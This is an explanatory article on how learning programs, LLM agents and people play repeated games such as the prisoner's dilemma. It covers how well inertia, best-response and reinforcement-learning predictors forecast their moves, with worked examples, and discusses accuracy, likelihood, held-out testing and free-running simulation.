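# How AI agents play repeated games, and whether simple behavioural models predict them

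## Repeated games, three simple predictors, and how a prediction is scored

In a repeated game, the same players play the same small game many times and can react to earlier rounds. Economists and psychologists have long used such games to study cooperation and competition between people, and researchers now have AI agents play them too. Some of these agents are small learning programs that start with no knowledge of the game and adjust to the payoffs they receive. Others are LLM agents, which are large language models that receive the rules and the history of play as text and return an action. The opponent may be a fixed program, a person or another model. When the opponent is a copy of the agent, the setup is called self-play.

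Such an experiment produces a list of moves, which we can use to test whether a simple rule would have predicted them. Three rules recur in the literature: the agent repeats its last move, chooses the move with the highest payoff against what the opponent has been doing, or favours moves that have given it high payoffs. Researchers first built these models for people. If one of them fits an AI agent, someone who works alongside the agent can anticipate its moves without knowing how it works internally. But whether a rule fits depends a good deal on how its predictions are scored, and scoring is easier to get wrong than one might expect.

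### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the single game, with fixed actions and payoffs, that the players meet again in every round. The most familiar one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D) without seeing the other's choice, and they earn points as follows, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
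| Agent plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff given what the opponent does, or what the agent expects the opponent to do. Here D is the best response to either action, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players meet once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would earn more if they both cooperated.

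In a single round, a strategy is a move or a probability distribution over moves, but in a repeated game it is a plan that gives a move for every possible history. Two simple plans come up very often. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats an action after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. With the payoffs above, 5 and 3 usually count as good, and 1 and 0 as bad.

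According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about later rounds can use the threat of punishment to sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the opponent could hold them to. Permanent defection, permanent cooperation and many patterns in between can all occur in equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so knowing only that the players are in equilibrium does little to predict their next move.

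A known last round is the exception. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Whether an experimenter tells the agents how many rounds they will play is therefore an important part of the design.

### The predictors as formulas

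Write a(t) for the agent's move in round t, o(t) for the opponent's move and r(t) for the payoff the agent received.

The inertia baseline, also called persistence, predicts that the agent will do again what it did last:

a(t) = a(t−1)

In a softer version, the agent repeats its last action with probability w and divides the remaining 1 − w equally among its other actions. Setting w = 1 gives the strict rule. With two actions, w = 0.5 is a coin toss, and a lower w describes an agent that tends to alternate. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives a version with a longer memory, the "choice kernel", which tracks how often the agent has recently taken each action and makes the frequent ones more likely. None of these versions uses payoffs.

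The best-response predictor does use payoffs, together with a guess about the opponent. Let u(a, o) be what action a pays against o. The one-round version assumes that the opponent will repeat its last move:

a(t) = the action a that maximises u(a, o(t−1))

Fictitious play replaces the last move with the whole record. Let b(o) be the share of past rounds in which the opponent played o:

a(t) = the action a that maximises Σ b(o) · u(a, o), summed over the opponent's actions o

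The versions can disagree. Suppose that both players score only when they choose the same letter, and that the opponent has played A, A, A, B. The best response to the last move is B, but fictitious play gives A because the opponent has played A more often. In the prisoner's dilemma the versions always agree, because D is the best response to any belief. The best-response predictor then always predicts defection and does not use the history, so that game is a rather poor test of whether an agent is forming beliefs about its opponent.

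The reinforcement-learning baseline has no model of the opponent. It keeps a value Q for each action and, after each round, moves the value of the action just taken some way towards the payoff it earned:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the value moves halfway to the latest payoff; at 1 it forgets everything earlier. The values of the other actions stay where they were. One can then predict the action with the highest value, or turn the values into probabilities by the softmax rule:

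P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), summed over all actions b

The parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. If C has value 2 and D has value 1, the probability of choosing C is 0.5 when β = 0, 0.73 when β = 1, and 0.99 when β = 5. Some writers use a temperature τ = 1/β instead. Softmax also works on the expected payoffs of fictitious play, so a best-response predictor can produce probabilities too.

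Reinforcement learning and fictitious play look like rival accounts of learning. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, treated them as two settings of one model, experience-weighted attraction or EWA. Each action j has an attraction A(j,t), and a separate quantity N(t) measures how much experience the player has gathered:

N(t) = ρN(t−1) + 1

A(j,t) = { φN(t−1)A(j,t−1) + [δ + (1 − δ)I(j,t)] · π(j,t) } / N(t)

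Here π(j,t) is the payoff from action j against the opponent's actual move in round t, whether or not the agent played j, and I(j,t) is 1 if the agent played j and 0 otherwise. Softmax, or a similar rule, turns attractions into choices. The parameters φ and ρ make old attractions and old experience fade, respectively.

The parameter δ is the weight on payoffs that the agent could have received but did not. Suppose both players cooperate in a round, so the agent earns 3 but would have earned 5 by defecting. The bracketed term credits C with 3 whatever the value of δ. It credits D with nothing if δ = 0, as in reinforcement learning, with 2.5 if δ = 0.5, and with 5 if δ = 1. If δ = 1 and φ = ρ = 1, and the player starts with no experience, each attraction is the average payoff the action would have earned against the opponent's past moves, which is fictitious play. If δ = 0 and ρ = 0, attractions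 accumulate the payoffs of chosen actions only. This closely resembles the value update above, except that the attraction of an unchosen action can fade in EWA but does not change in the value update.

All of these learning models base a player's choices on past play. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, call such models "foresight-free" because they leave out the possibility that a choice made now will change the player's surroundings later. This omission matters more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in most settings, because the opponent may retaliate.

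### Ten rounds, worked through

The following table shows a hypothetical record of play between an agent and its opponent. Scoring covers rounds 2 to 10, because round 1 has no earlier moves to predict from. The best-response column predicts the agent's best response to the opponent's last move. The reinforcement column predicts that the agent takes the action with the higher value, with values that start at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5.

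| Round | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Inertia | Best response | Reinforcement | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | C ✓ | D ✗ | C ✓ | C ✓ |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | C ✓ | D ✗ | C ✓ | C ✓ |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | C ✗ | D ✓ | C ✗ | D ✓ |
| 5 | D | D | 1 | D ✓ | D ✓ | C ✗ | D ✓ |
| 6 | D | D | 1 | D ✓ | D ✓ | C ✗ | D ✓ |
| 7 | D | C | 5 | D ✓ | D ✓ | C ✗ | D ✓ |
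| 8 | C | C | 3 | D ✗ | D ✗ | D ✗ | C ✓ |
| 9 | C | C | 3 | C ✓ | D ✗ | D ✗ | C ✓ |
| 10 | C | C | 3 | C ✓ | D ✗ | D ✗ | C ✓ |
| Right | | | | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The inertia column is the agent's own column moved down one row, and the tit-for-tat column is the opponent's column moved down one row. The best-response column is D in every row, so it is right whenever the agent defects.

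Under the reinforcement model, the payoff of 3 in round 1 raises the value of C from 0 to 1.5, and the next 3 raises it to 2.25. The payoff of 0 in round 3 halves it to 1.125. The agent then switches to D, whose value rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over rounds 4 to 6. That is still below 1.125, so the model wrongly predicts C through round 7. A payoff of 5 in round 7 raises the value of D to 2.94, but the agent returns to C in round 8. The value of C rises to 2.06 after round 8 and 2.53 after round 9, still below the value of D, so the last three predictions are all D. Over the whole game, the model predicts less accurately than random guessing would on average.

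Win-stay, lose-shift gets 5 of 9. It correctly predicts the first switch, since a payoff of 0 is a loss, but it wrongly predicts that the agent will leave D after each payoff of 1 and stay with D after the payoff of 5.

### Accuracy and the rounds where something changes

Accuracy is the share of rounds predicted correctly. Inertia scores 78 percent, second only to the perfect rule, but it doesn't explain why the agent ever changes its move. If an agent changes its move in a fraction s of rounds, strict inertia is right in exactly 1 − s of them. For example, inertia is 95 percent accurate for an agent that switches once in twenty rounds, whether the agent is reasoning carefully about its opponent or is stuck. So a report that a learning model predicts 90 percent of an agent's moves is not very informative without inertia's accuracy on the same moves.

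The remedy is to score the rounds of change separately. In the example the agent changes in rounds 4 and 8.

| Predictor | Right when the agent changed (2 rounds) | Right when it repeated (7 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0 | 7 |
| Best response | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement | 0 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 7 |

Strict inertia scores zero in the first column for every agent and every game, because it never predicts a change. The second column is still needed because a bad rule can get a perfect score in the first. In a game with two actions, a rule that always predicts the opposite of the agent's last action catches every change and gets every other round wrong. Best response has this fault to some extent, since it predicted a change in five rounds (2, 3, 4, 9 and 10) and the agent changed its action in only one of them.

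### Likelihood and held-out data

Unlike accuracy, likelihood depends on how confident each prediction was. It is the probability that a model gives to the agent's actual sequence of moves, found by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each move. This product becomes tiny over many rounds, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They often report the negative of that sum, where lower is better.

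For inertia with repeat probability w, the likelihood of the nine scored rounds is w⁷(1 − w)². This is largest at w = 7/9, the observed share of repetitions, where the log-likelihood is −4.77, compared with −6.24 for a coin toss. If w is raised to 0.95, the predictions stay the same in every round and accuracy is still 7 of 9, but the log-likelihood falls to −6.35, worse than the coin, because the model gives each of the two changes a probability of only 0.05. With w = 1 the likelihood is zero, because the strict rule gives any change a probability of zero.

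The two measures give different results on real data from a recent experiment with LLM agents. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran groups of sixteen agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025. In each round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had three neighbours rather than one fixed opponent, but the predictors still apply. In fictitious play, the value of a letter is 100b − 50(1 − b), where b is the share of remembered rounds in which partners chose it. In the reinforcement model, the value is the average payoff the agent earned from that letter over the same remembered rounds, or 0 if the agent had not tried it.

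After the early rounds, the two models reached similar accuracy. Fictitious play had the better likelihood at every memory length tested. The reinforcement model more often gave high probability to letters that the agents did not pick, although its fitted temperature implied more decisive choices. Part of the similarity in accuracy may come from how Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted ties. They marked a prediction correct if the agent's choice was among the top-valued letters. If an agent remembers two rounds and failed in both with different letters, the reinforcement model gives those two letters −50 and the other eight 0, so any of the eight counts as a correct prediction. Likelihood is stricter because the model has to divide its probability among the eight.

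They also checked whether the fit came only from the late rounds, when most agents had settled on a letter. Both models did much better than random choice even while many letters were in use. But they didn't compare the models with inertia in this check, so we don't know how much of the accuracy could be matched by simply predicting that each agent repeats its last choice.

Most models also have parameters, and whoever fits them can choose values that make the model look better than it is. The reinforcement rule scored 2 of 9 above with a learning rate of 0.5. With a rate of 0.9 it scores 5 for the same agent, because the early rewards for cooperation then lose influence quickly enough for the rule to predict D in rounds 5 to 7. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case, a "model" that fits perfectly but predicts nothing because it has one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the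 person made.

To guard against this, researchers can fit the parameters on some of the play and score the model on the rest, called held-out data. Doing so can reverse the ranking of models. In Camerer and Ho's 1997 working paper on EWA, reinforcement models often beat belief-based models on the data used for fitting but did worse on the held-out data. When holding data back is impractical, a common substitute is the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log L + k log T, where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of observations. Lower scores are better, and each parameter adds log T to the score. In the ten-round example, the score is 11.7 for inertia with a fitted w and 12.5 for the parameter-free coin, so the penalty for inertia's one parameter offsets most of its advantage in fit.

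The difficulty of the test also depends on which data are held out from fitting. Predicting the last rounds of a game is fairly easy if the agent's play has already settled by then. Predicting whole games against opponents absent from the fitting data is much harder.

### Predicting the next move and reproducing the game

Everything so far concerns one-step prediction, in which the model uses the true history up to each round to predict only the next move. A wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones, because the true move replaces it before the next prediction. Free-running reproduction instead lets the fitted model play in the agent's place, with its own moves becoming its history, and compares the resulting play with the original.

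When the strict inertia rule runs freely from an opening C, it cooperates for all ten rounds and misses both changes of move in the record. The reinforcement rule, run freely at a rate of 0.5 against the opponent's recorded moves, also cooperates in every round. It never tries D, so D's value stays at 0, while C's value falls but never reaches 0. When given the true history, the same rule predicted D for rounds 8 to 10. Tit-for-tat reproduces all ten moves.

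In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) give a cleaner demonstration. They simulated a learner choosing between two symbols, one rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and swapped the two after fifteen trials. The learner was a reinforcement model with some noise in its values, so its choices tended to come in runs. They then fitted two simple rules to those choices. A repetition rule, which does not depend on rewards, had a higher likelihood than win-stay, lose-shift. But when they simulated both fitted rules playing the task from the start, the repetition rule could not follow the swap at all. They compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is right more often than chance but useless for simulating a season. In their survey of about 300 cognitive science papers,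 up to 82 percent of the modelling studies did not simulate their fitted models in this way.

Win-stay, lose-shift scored worse on likelihood, which Wilson and Collins take as a sign that it too lacks something important. A comparison ranks only the rules included in it, so this one does not show that win-stay, lose-shift is the right model.

Conversely, a model can reproduce an agent's play well but predict its individual moves poorly. If an agent chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, no rule can predict its next move more than a third of the time, but a model that chooses the same way reproduces every important feature of its play.

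Unlike a fixed environment, an opponent in a repeated game reacts to the agent's moves, so one wrong move can change the rounds that follow. Suppose a model that plays tit-for-tat with a rare slip replaces the agent against a strict tit-for-tat opponent. The two cooperate until the model defects once by accident. The opponent copies the defection one round later, when the model has already gone back to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting until the model slips again. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating. The same model would have looked nearly perfect if it had been scored only on predicting each next move of an agent that always cooperated.

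For this reason, a free-running test usually compares features of the play rather than the moves in each round. If the model involves chance, its moves will differ between simulations anyway. Two obvious features to check are the rate of cooperation and the length of unbroken runs of the same move. Wilson and Collins use the probability of repeating a choice after a reward and after no reward, which the same code can compute from the agent's moves and the model's.

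## How well the simple models predicted human players

Economists and psychologists tested these models on people long before anyone fitted them to an AI agent. Their results help in judging the later cases, because whether 80 percent accuracy is good for a model of an AI agent depends partly on how accurately similar models predict people in a similar game. Learning models predicted people's average play well in games where each player has a reason to be unpredictable. They did badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until researchers narrowed down what they assumed the players were learning.

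### Average play in games with a mixed equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players choose at random, showing each side half the time. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. With uneven payoffs the probabilities move away from one half, but the equilibrium still gives a definite prediction, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

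Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find in which people had played such a game for at least 100 rounds, and added a new one. To predict each experiment, they estimated a model's parameters on the other experiments and then simulated the whole course of play. Even a reinforcement model with a single parameter predicted people's play better than equilibrium did. The predictions improved further when Erev and Roth added forgetting of old payoffs and occasional experimentation to the model, or replaced it with a probabilistic version of fictitious play.

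In their 2007 note, Erev and Roth use a free-running but forgiving test, comparing people and simulated players by how often they chose each action over long blocks of rounds. The simulated players followed the main trends both in games where people ended near equilibrium and in games where they stayed far from it. The comparison doesn't show whether the model could have predicted a particular person's next move.

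The choice of games was another weakness. Equilibrium predicted play much less accurately in some experimenters' games than in others', so the collection could not show how well either theory does on average. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) therefore used forty randomly drawn games. In each game, one player's gain was the other's loss, and the only equilibrium was mixed. Fixed pairs played 500 rounds, with four cents at stake in each round. The researchers fitted the learning models to one sample of games and used them to predict play in the other.

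They measured each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is the number of pairs one would have to watch playing a game before their average predicted a new pair as well as the model does. Suppose that pairs playing the same game differ from one another with variance σ², and that the model's prediction misses the true average by b. Then the expected squared errors for a new pair are:

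Average of n observed pairs: σ² + σ²/n

Model: σ² + b²

The two errors are equal when n = σ²/b². Both include σ², so even a model that predicts the average exactly will still miss each new pair by that pair's distance from the average.

Over the first 100 rounds, equilibrium predicted play less accurately than data from one observed pair of players did, while the best reinforcement models were as accurate as data from just over 37 pairs. Over the last 100 rounds, equilibrium was as accurate as data from between one and two pairs, and every other model was as accurate as data from more than ten. A version of fictitious play did better than reinforcement learning in those rounds. A model with no learning also did better than reinforcement learning, which suggests that play had largely settled by then.

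A simple model could predict how people played games even when its parameters came from elsewhere. Erev and Roth report a value of 16.7 pairs for a variant of fictitious play whose two parameters came from a study of people making decisions alone.

Reinforcement learning and fictitious play both did well, so Camerer and Ho tested whether people do some of each. They fitted a combined model, EWA, to part of three experimental data sets and used it to predict the rest. The parameter δ was generally around 0.5, meaning that a missed payoff influenced people about half as strongly as one they received. In most cases, Camerer and Ho could reject both pure reinforcement learning and pure belief learning in favour of the combination, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho,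 Camerer and Chong later replaced EWA's main parameters with functions of the player's experience, leaving one to estimate. Across seven games, this "self-tuning" version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original EWA did.

### Predicting one player's next move

A correct prediction of average behaviour can be useless to someone playing the game. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with matching pennies. If a population shows heads half the time, the best prediction of its average is fifty-fifty, and a player who relies on it cannot expect to win more than half the rounds. To do better, the player has to know about patterns in the opponent's choices, such as a tendency to show heads three times and then tails three times. The classic learning models are poorly suited to this because they usually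 adjust their probabilities in small steps, and they would fail even against a player who alternates between heads and tails.

Kolumbus and Noti tested this on twelve games with two actions per player and a unique mixed equilibrium. The data came from 108 experimental sessions of 200 rounds. After they dropped the first and last ten rounds, 155,520 moves were left to predict. They trained neural networks on eleven games and tested them on the twelfth, leaving out each game in turn. The networks took as input the last twenty moves of both players but not the payoffs.

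The best network, a convolutional network that looks for short patterns in a sequence, predicted 79.5 percent of moves correctly. It beat Erev and Roth's reinforcement model, a version of fictitious play, inertia (predicting that players repeat their last action), and a rule that predicts the player's most frequent recent action. It also beat the best fixed prediction, which is based on how often people actually played each action in the game. Kolumbus and Noti describe another type of network, which reached 74.5 percent, as similar to inertia, so the best network's margin over inertia was fairly small, at about five percentage points.

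A player who best responded to the network's predictions would have earned 87.5 percent as much as a player with perfect foresight, compared with 78.3 percent for one who best responded to the best fixed prediction.

Adding the payoffs improved a network's predictions when it had only a few past rounds to work from. With more than eleven rounds of history, the networks without payoffs predicted better. People presumably still cared about the payoffs, but their recent moves already contained whatever information the network could use.

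### Inertia in the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simple learning models failed to predict even average behaviour. Erev and Roth describe an experiment by Rapoport and Chammah in which people played the game 300 times against the same opponent. Cooperation rose from about 30 percent in the second block of fifty rounds to above 50 percent in the last block. The models, which have no foresight, predict a decline instead. In a later replication by Danieli, fixed pairs reached 65 percent cooperation in the last block. When Danieli reshuffled the partners after every round, cooperation fell to 15 percent, much as the models would predict. The models seem to fail mainly because fixed partners can reward and punish each other.

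Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, combined 168,386 decisions from experiments with thirty game structures. The structures varied in payoffs, expected length, whether players knew in advance when the game would end, and the chance that the experiment would randomly flip a player's move. They fitted one logistic regression to the first move of each repeated game, using only the features of the game, and another to later moves, adding the round number and both players' previous moves. They tested the model by predicting play in each structure after fitting it to the other twenty-nine.

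| Model | First move, % correct | Later moves, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both regressions | 68 | 86 |
| First-move regression only | 62 | 68 |
| Later-move regression only | 57 | 85 |
| Self-tuning EWA | 48 | 62 |
| Average cooperation rate | 48 | 62 |

Self-tuning EWA, which had done well in other games, was no more accurate here than predicting from the average cooperation rate. Nay and Vorobeychik point out that it accounts for payoffs but not for features such as the game's expected length. In their own model, the strongest predictor of a player's next move was that player's previous move.

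They also measured inertia, the probability that a player cooperates after cooperating in the previous round. Across the thirty structures, their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with observed inertia. Inertia was higher in games that players expected to last longer, in games with no fixed end, and in games where a cooperator gained more from the other player's cooperation. They measured that gain as (R − S)/(T − S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, S is the payoff from cooperating alone and T is the payoff from defecting alone. With the payoffs used in the previous section, it is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. Expected length was the strongest of these predictors, with a correlation of 0.71.

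The figure of 0.74 seems to come from a version of the model that Nay and Vorobeychik had refitted to all thirty structures, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracies in the table. Their measure of inertia also counts only repeated cooperation. It would be 0.9 for people who cooperated at random in 90 percent of rounds, even though their previous moves had no influence on them. Expected length and the cooperator's gain also had the two largest effects on cooperation overall, so the pattern may partly reflect that some games produce more cooperation.

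If people mostly repeat their earlier moves, their first moves should have lasting effects. Nay and Vorobeychik checked this by simulating an average game from their data. Later cooperation was 18 percent when every player opened by defecting and 68 percent when every player opened by cooperating.

### Six parameters for average cooperation

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, built their model around the first move. They used 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. In each session, people played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a randomly chosen partner for each one. After every round, the current game continued with a fixed probability. On average, people cooperated as follows:

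| Situation | Cooperation, % |
|---|---|
| First round with a new partner | 47.1 |
| Both cooperated in the last round | 96.6 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 33.2 |
| Only the player cooperated | 30.6 |
| Both defected | 5.2 |

These averages do not look like tit-for-tat, because people cooperated almost equally often whether only the partner or only the player had cooperated in the previous round. Win-stay, lose-shift fits no better, since it would return to cooperation after mutual defection. Strict inertia would have been right in about 86 percent of the rounds after the first. Nay and Vorobeychik's model reached the same accuracy on its own collection of experiments, so inertia could account for most of their result.

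In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, play after the first round depends only on the outcome of the previous round, with the same three probabilities for everyone in every game. Learning affects only the first round with each new partner:

P(cooperate in the first round) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bΔ + e)))

The quantity Δ describes how favourable the game is to cooperation, and e is the player's experience, which starts at 0. To define Δ, rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, l the loss from cooperating against a defector, and q the probability that the game continues. Then:

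Δ = q − (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

The fraction is the value of q at which a player does equally well by always defecting or by cooperating until someone defects, if the player thinks the partner is equally likely to do either. With the payoffs in the previous section, g = 1 and l = 0.5, so the fraction is 0.6. If q is 0.8, then Δ is 0.2.

After each repeated game, the model adds λV to e if the player opened with cooperation and subtracts λV if the player opened with defection. V is the player's total payoff from that game, and λ sets the speed of learning. This is reinforcement learning applied to the opening move, so a cooperative opening gets credit for the later rounds of mutual cooperation it made possible. The round-by-round models leave out this credit.

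Under the paper's estimates (a = −0.268, b = 1.291, λ = 0.182), a newcomer to the example game opens with cooperation about 50 percent of the time. If the first game lasts five rounds and both players cooperate throughout, the player earns 5 and has a 71 percent chance of opening the next game with cooperation. If the player instead opens by defecting against a cooperator and both defect from then on, the player earns 2 and the chance falls to 41 percent.

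The authors predicted each session by simulating a population from the start, using only the session's payoffs, continuation probability, and number and lengths of games. The next table gives the typical error in predicted average cooperation, calculated as the square root of the mean squared errors they report. In the right-hand column, the test games were either more favourable or less favourable to cooperation than any of the games used for fitting.

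| Predictor | Error in new sessions, percentage points | Error in new kinds of game, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Linear regression on Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Six-parameter learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The learning model's advantage over machine learning in new sessions is too small to be statistically significant. In new kinds of game, the advantage is larger and is significant against every machine-learning method except one, where it narrowly misses significance. Machine learning might do better with more data, since 161 sessions is a small sample for these methods.

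### Why so few parameters are enough

The cooperation rates in the table explain much of this success. Two players who make the same choice almost always repeat it, whether they cooperated or defected. Only 14 percent of choices followed a round in which the players had chosen differently. After such a round, each player in the fitted model cooperates with probability 0.355, so both cooperate 13 percent of the time and both defect 42 percent of the time. Most mismatched pairs therefore soon settle into one of the two stable patterns, usually defection. Once a model predicts people's first moves, it has little left to predict about average cooperation. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted cooperation within a match from the outcome of its first round, adding the features of the game barely improved the fit.

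The model can produce many of the differences between people while giving every player the same parameters. Two simulated players who start out identical may meet different partners, earn different payoffs and end up with opposite habits. This is how the model accounts for people who keep defecting in games that strongly favour cooperation. Allowing two types of player added seven parameters and barely reduced the error.

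People would also gain little from learning in later rounds. In simulations where everyone else followed the fitted model, a player who could not learn or adjust to the game earned 43.6 points per session on a standardised scale. Learning how to open raised this to 54.3, and learning in every round raised it only to 55.4. The paper suggests that people learn where they gain the most from it, but this is a conjecture about their motives.

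The model has few parameters, but it cannot predict every session. In one game where Δ was 0.11, simulated groups of fourteen people played through 10,000 repeated games. Average cooperation still ranged from 0 to 79 percent across the middle 90 percent of groups, because small chance events early on led them to different outcomes. The model also covers only games in which players see each other's moves correctly. When moves can go wrong by accident, people seem to base their choices on more of the earlier rounds.

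### What counts as a good prediction

The same research shows that predictions of single moves need a different standard. Slides for a talk on this work, *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog, 2022), compare predictions of each player's next action in the last third of the repeated games, with loss measured as the average negative log-likelihood.

| Predictor | Accuracy, % | Loss |
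|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 87.3 | 0.383 |
| Fixed probabilities given the last round | 81.4 | 0.343 |
| First-round learning model | 90.4 | 0.266 |
| Machine learning using three past rounds | 93.8 | 0.164 |

The learning model was only three points more accurate than inertia, and machine learning was another three points more accurate. Fixed probabilities were less accurate than inertia but had a better likelihood. Models fitted to single moves also gave noisy and unstable predictions of average cooperation. This fitting method rewards a model for predicting each easy repetition, but the average depends most on the opening moves.

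A good model of people predicts average cooperation in a new session with a typical error of about 12 percentage points, roughly half the error of predicting the same rate for every session. For single moves, the best methods were five to seven percentage points more accurate than inertia, which predicts that people repeat their last move. Raw accuracy can't be compared across games. A score of 80 percent would match the best network in Kolumbus and Noti's mixed-equilibrium games, but would be worse than inertia in the prisoner's dilemma.

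## Q-learning programs in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games

Researchers fit learning models to people because they can't see the rule a person follows. They don't have to infer a Q-learning program's rule, which is a few lines of code. Yet someone who knows the rule can only partly predict how two such programs will end up playing the prisoner's dilemma, and whether they can often depends on settings that look like technical details.

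### A Q-learner with one round of memory

The reinforcement-learning baseline keeps one value for each action. Q-learning keeps one value for each action in each state, and here the state is what both players did in the last round. The prisoner's dilemma has four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move first, so the agent keeps eight values. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives payoff r and arrives in state s′. It then updates a single value:

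Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The last term is the value of the best action in the new state, multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. It makes the value of a move depend on later payoffs, which the "foresight-free" models of human learning leave out. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting once for 5 and then earning 1 forever is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. A learner that had estimated both values correctly would keep cooperating with a partner who punishes defection.

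But the learner finds these values only by trying actions, while its opponent is changing too. In each round, it explores (picks an action at random) with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Programmers usually shrink ε over time, so play starts out random and ends up deterministic.

Suppose two learners defect in every state. If only one of them tries C, it earns 0 and its value for C falls, so defection persists. If both try C in the same round, each earns 3 and its value for C rises. A few such rounds can lead the pair to cooperate, if they occur before exploration fades. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners can converge to cooperative strategies, though the proof relies on their initial values.

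### Twelve games, played by people and by programs

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, a discussion paper from Düsseldorf, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners play twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that people had played in the laboratory. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both defected, they earned 25 each. The games differed in the reward for mutual cooperation, R, which was 32, 40 or 48, and in δ, which was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For the human players, δ was the probability that the game continued after each round. The researchers recruited 240 people for the four games with high R and high δ, and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

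Each simulation trained two new learners against each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or a billion rounds had passed. The programs then stopped learning and played 1,000 more rounds, which the researchers used to measure cooperation. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per game. The baseline settings were one round of memory, α = 0.15, and enough exploration that the programs would try each of the eight values about 20 times by chance alone.

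| Cooperation, % (people / Q-learners) | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| δ = 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 68 / 31 |
| δ = 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| δ = 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learning programs in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one of the other four (δ = 0.9, R = 40), the gap was 41 percentage points, so the non-significant results are not evidence that people and programs behaved alike. The significance test compares ranks, and in that game some pairs of programs cooperated almost fully while others hardly cooperated at all.

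Both groups responded to the incentives in much the same way, but equilibrium theory predicts only loosely how much they cooperated. Players can sustain cooperation by threatening permanent defection if δ is at least (50 − R)/25, which holds in every game except the one with δ = 0.5 and R = 32. In four of the other eleven games, the learners still cooperated at most 3 percent of the time.

The learning rule and the game also aren't enough to predict what a particular pair will do. At δ = 0.95 and R = 40, the average cooperation rate was 55 percent, with a standard deviation between simulations of 47 percentage points. The standard deviation would be about 50 if every pair either always cooperated or always defected, so few pairs cooperated at a rate close to the average.

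More exploration raises the learners' cooperation relative to people's in some cases and lowers it in others. In the next table, a positive number means the learners cooperated more than people did. "High exploration" means the learners would try each value about 1,000 times by chance alone.

| Learners minus people, percentage points | Baseline | High exploration, memory 1 | High exploration, memory 2 | High exploration, memory 3 |
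|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.90, R = 40 | −41 | −60 | −63 | −62 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 48 | −23 | −7 | +11 | +5 |
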